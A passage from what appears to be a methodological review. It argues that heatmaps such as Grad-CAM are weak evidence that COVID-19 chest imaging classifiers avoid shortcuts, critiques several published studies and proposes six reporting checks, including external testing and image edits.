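A paper that follows CLAIM can still leave confounding by source unreported. Tejani and colleagues ask authors to describe patients' characteristics in each partition (the training, tuning and test sets) and to report systematic differences between partitions, but confounding by source is a difference between classes. Suppose half the images in every partition show COVID-19 patients with a mean age of 55, and the other half show healthy children with a mean age of 3. The mean age is 29 in every partition, so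 a table comparing partitions would show no difference in age, even though the network could separate the classes by age alone.

Okada and colleagues avoided this problem by breaking down each partition by diagnosis. In the training data for one of their models, the mean age was 62.0 for COVID-19, 65.7 for other lung diseases and 60.3 for patients without lung disease. Readers can see from these figures that the model had little to gain from recognising age. No heatmap in the 2020 and 2021 papers gave comparable reassurance about any shortcut.

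In *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images based on COVID-19 detection studies*, Hryniewska and colleagues (2021) found mistakes in how COVID-19 imaging teams collected data, developed models and constructed explanations, and they set out minimum conditions for a reliable diagnostic model. Their checklist covers how the work is done, whereas CLAIM mainly covers how it is described, so a team could comply with CLAIM while using a badly confounded dataset if it described that dataset accurately.

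### Claims in papers since 2022

Explanation methods became more common in medical research during the pandemic. *A historical perspective of biomedical explainable AI research*, a study of 1,603 labelled papers, suggests that COVID-19 may have driven the increase. But interest was already growing before 2020, so the pandemic's effect is hard to isolate.

Some later papers repeated the old inference almost unchanged. Ullah, Usman and colleagues (2023), in *Densely attention mechanism based network for COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays*, trained a network called DAM-Net on COVIDx and reported an accuracy of 97.22%. They printed Grad-CAM heatmaps for the three classes, then a figure of attention maps, which they considered more detailed. They wrote that "we can verify" from this figure that the model wasn't basing its decisions on inappropriate parts of the X-rays.

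The same paper's cross-dataset test is much better evidence. Ullah and colleagues trained the network on four of the five collections in COVIDx and tested it on the fifth. They did this three times, holding out a different collection each time.

| Collection left out of training | COVID-19 images | Other images | Accuracy | Always naming the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's repository | 187 | 73 | 93.07% | 71.9% |
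| Actualmed | 58 | 127 | 94.59% | 68.6% |
| COVID-19 Chest X-ray Dataset Initiative | 55 | 0 | 90.90% | 100% |

The first two results are well above what a program could achieve by ignoring the image. The third doesn't measure false alarms, because every image showed COVID-19. The first may also be too favourable, because one of the four training collections, the COVID-19 radiography database, included images from Cohen's repository, and Ullah and colleagues don't describe a check for duplicates. Even so, this test could have shown that the network depended on the source of the images, and it's hard to see how the attention maps could have shown that.

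Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, tried to improve the heatmaps with adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small alterations designed to fool it. They report that this moved Grad-CAM heat away from annotations and devices, kept more of it within the lungs and brought it closer to radiologists' findings. They used COVID-QU-Ex, the dataset in which Müller and colleagues had found heat over text in the corners.

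This may be a real improvement, since the adversarially trained networks also did much better on altered images. But resisting small alterations is different from performing well at another hospital, and Viviano and colleagues had already shown that a training method can improve heatmaps without improving predictions on images where a shortcut no longer works.

*Uncertain-CAM* combines several networks and scores their Grad-CAM heatmaps by how much they overlap with areas marked by physicians. This is a clear advance on judging heatmaps by eye. However, all the sample heatmaps come from COVID-19 patients whom the networks had correctly identified. The paper also recommends explainable models to confirm that there are no data leaks, but heatmaps can't reveal duplicated images.

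High scores on public benchmarks also remained common. The systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists a lung CT classifier by Hasan and colleagues with 99.77% accuracy and a COVID-19 X-ray classifier by Rajpoot and colleagues with 99.00%. Both teams used Grad-CAM, and Rajpoot's also used three other explanation methods. The review records only benchmark or internal testing for either system. These examples don't establish how common this is, but they show that teams could still publish several kinds of explanation without testing their models in another hospital.

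### A hospital system checked with ten heatmaps

Okada and colleagues had far better data than most teams had in 2020. Twelve Japanese emergency centres supplied 2,400,200 CT slices from 5,156 patients, of whom 1,644 had COVID-19 and 2,607 had other lung diseases. The team trained one model to classify single slices and another to classify a patient's whole scan. On a test set of 406 consecutive patients from two hospitals, the whole-scan model had an AUC of 0.953. Four hospitals had installed the system by the time the paper appeared.

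Okada and colleagues cited DeGrave and colleagues' point that external data alone can't establish a model's robustness, and then made heatmaps with an older gradient method. A supplement shows five heatmaps for each model: two from COVID-19 patients, two from patients with other pneumonias and one from a normal case. The models appeared to respond to ground-glass opacities and nodules. The team took this to suggest that the models were unlikely to have overfitted to particular hospitals or makes of scanner.

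Unlike DeGrave's team, Okada and colleagues don't report editing the images to test what the heatmaps suggested. Their software also cropped each slice to the lungs before passing it to the models, so there was less outside the lungs for the heatmaps to highlight. Even when a heatmap highlights an opacity, the model may still be relying on a scanner's noise or contrast.

The heatmaps also don't show how the whole-scan model did the most useful thing it did, which was to distinguish COVID-19 from other lung diseases. The model correctly ruled out COVID-19 in 142 of the 156 test patients who had other lung diseases, but its heatmaps highlight ground-glass opacities and nodules in both COVID-19 and other pneumonias.

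The AUCs are better evidence for the team's conclusion. The whole-scan model's AUC fell from 0.982 on held-out patients to 0.953 on the test patients, a much smaller drop than in DeGrave's audit. However, the team had removed COVID-19 cases in which radiologists recorded no significant findings, so the results exclude some of the hardest patients.

Okada and colleagues ticked the checklist item on explanation methods "and how they were validated", but they list as a limitation that they evaluated the heatmaps only qualitatively. A tick can therefore mean that a team looked at some heatmaps and found them plausible, which any team with a favourable figure could claim.

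### One hundred heatmaps from PulmoX-Net

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PulmoX-Net*, reported how often their heatmaps looked wrong, which most earlier papers had left out. Their network sorts chest X-rays into nine groups, such as normal, inflammatory processes and chest wall changes. The team checked it in much the same way as COVID-19 classifiers, although it isn't one. It was 89.23% accurate on 1,347 test images from a public Kaggle dataset.

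Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps. They judged that 93% focused completely or partly on the lungs or thorax, and that 95% corresponded completely or partly to the expected abnormality. The mean score for clinical plausibility was 4.39 out of 5. In 9%, the clinicians saw heat that an artefact appeared to have caused.

A heatmap could easily count towards the 93%, because the thorax fills most of a chest X-ray and partial focus on it was enough. The percentages for focus and artefacts add up to 102%, so at least two heatmaps must have been counted both as focused on the lungs or thorax and as highlighting an artefact.

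The 9% may be the most informative figure in the review. If the 100 heatmaps were a random sample of the correct predictions, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 16%. The network classified about 1,202 test images correctly, so heatmaps may have highlighted artefacts in roughly 60 to 190 of them. Some of those classifications may have depended on the artefacts, but Wu and colleagues don't report removing artefacts to test this.

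All 100 heatmaps came from correctly classified images. The clinicians reviewed none of the about 145 test images that the network misclassified. Errors can reveal a shortcut when it points to the wrong class. For example, if the network associates a type of marker with inflammation, it may misclassify a healthy patient's X-ray that has that marker, and the heatmap might highlight the marker. The paper also doesn't say how the team chose the 100 images or whether the clinicians knew the network's predictions.

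Wu and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so images of one patient may be in both the training and test sets. They did no external test and say the model needs one before anyone considers clinical use. They also warn that Grad-CAM gives only a coarse location. Their review is a better report of heatmaps than the small selections of 2020 and 2021, but it provides little evidence about whether the network is sound.

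### A minimum reporting procedure

A team that wants to use heatmaps as evidence could report six checks. Each one comes from a study that used or proposed it.

1. Choose the images at random and include errors. DeGrave's team sorted 100 random X-rays from each dataset by hand, and CLAIM has an item on analysing misclassified cases. The number matters too. If 3% of a network's heatmaps have misplaced heat, 100 random ones will all look right only about 5% of the time.

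2. Measure how much of the heat falls inside the lungs. Yang and colleagues used a dataset that supplies a lung mask for all 33,920 images, so a program can do this without a radiologist. If $h_i$ is the heat at pixel $i$ and $M$ is the set of pixels inside the mask, the share is

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}h_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

The paper should also give the share of the image that the lungs occupy. If they fill 40% of it, an even heatmap would score 40%, so a score of 45% would mean little. Qiu's test, which moved the hot area to other positions, also provides a baseline for comparison.

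3. Make the same heatmaps for a deliberately confounded network. Adebayo and colleagues compared networks that did and didn't rely on a planted signal. A COVID-19 team could train a second copy of its network to name the source of each image, as Teixeira and colleagues did, and show both sets of heatmaps to radiologists without labels. If the radiologists can't tell which set came from the diagnostic network, its heatmaps aren't evidence that it learned the disease.

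4. Retrain the network with the lungs hidden. Sadre and colleagues proposed this as a routine check, and it doesn't require a heatmap at all. The paper should give the accuracy with and without the lungs, using both outlines and rectangles as masks.

5. Edit the images and measure the change in the output. DeGrave's team swapped markers and compared the effect with that of random patches. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* proposes an automated way to evaluate explanations of COVID-19 X-ray classifiers by altering patches of the image. A team should also change the contrast and sharpness of whole images, because heatmaps show diffuse shortcuts poorly.

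6. Test the network on patients from hospitals that supplied no training images. Each hospital should contribute both infected and uninfected patients. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a study by Pedrosa and colleagues in which COVID-19 systems did well on the datasets they had trained on and much worse on others.

The table compares three of the later papers with this procedure.

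| Check | Ullah and colleagues | Okada and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heatmaps, including errors | Not reported | Ten heatmaps, selection not explained | 100, all from correct predictions |
| Share of heat inside the lungs | Not reported | Not reported | Clinicians' ratings only |
| Deliberately confounded network | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lungs hidden | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
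| Image edits | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| External test | Three collections, each left out in turn | 406 patients from two hospitals | None |

Only the sixth check needs new patients. A team can do the first, second and fifth with the classifier it already has, and the third and fourth each mean training another network on the same images. Most of these networks start from ImageNet weights and train on a single graphics card, so the extra work is modest. Journal editors could reasonably ask for the first five checks from any team that cites heatmaps as evidence, even one without access to a second hospital.
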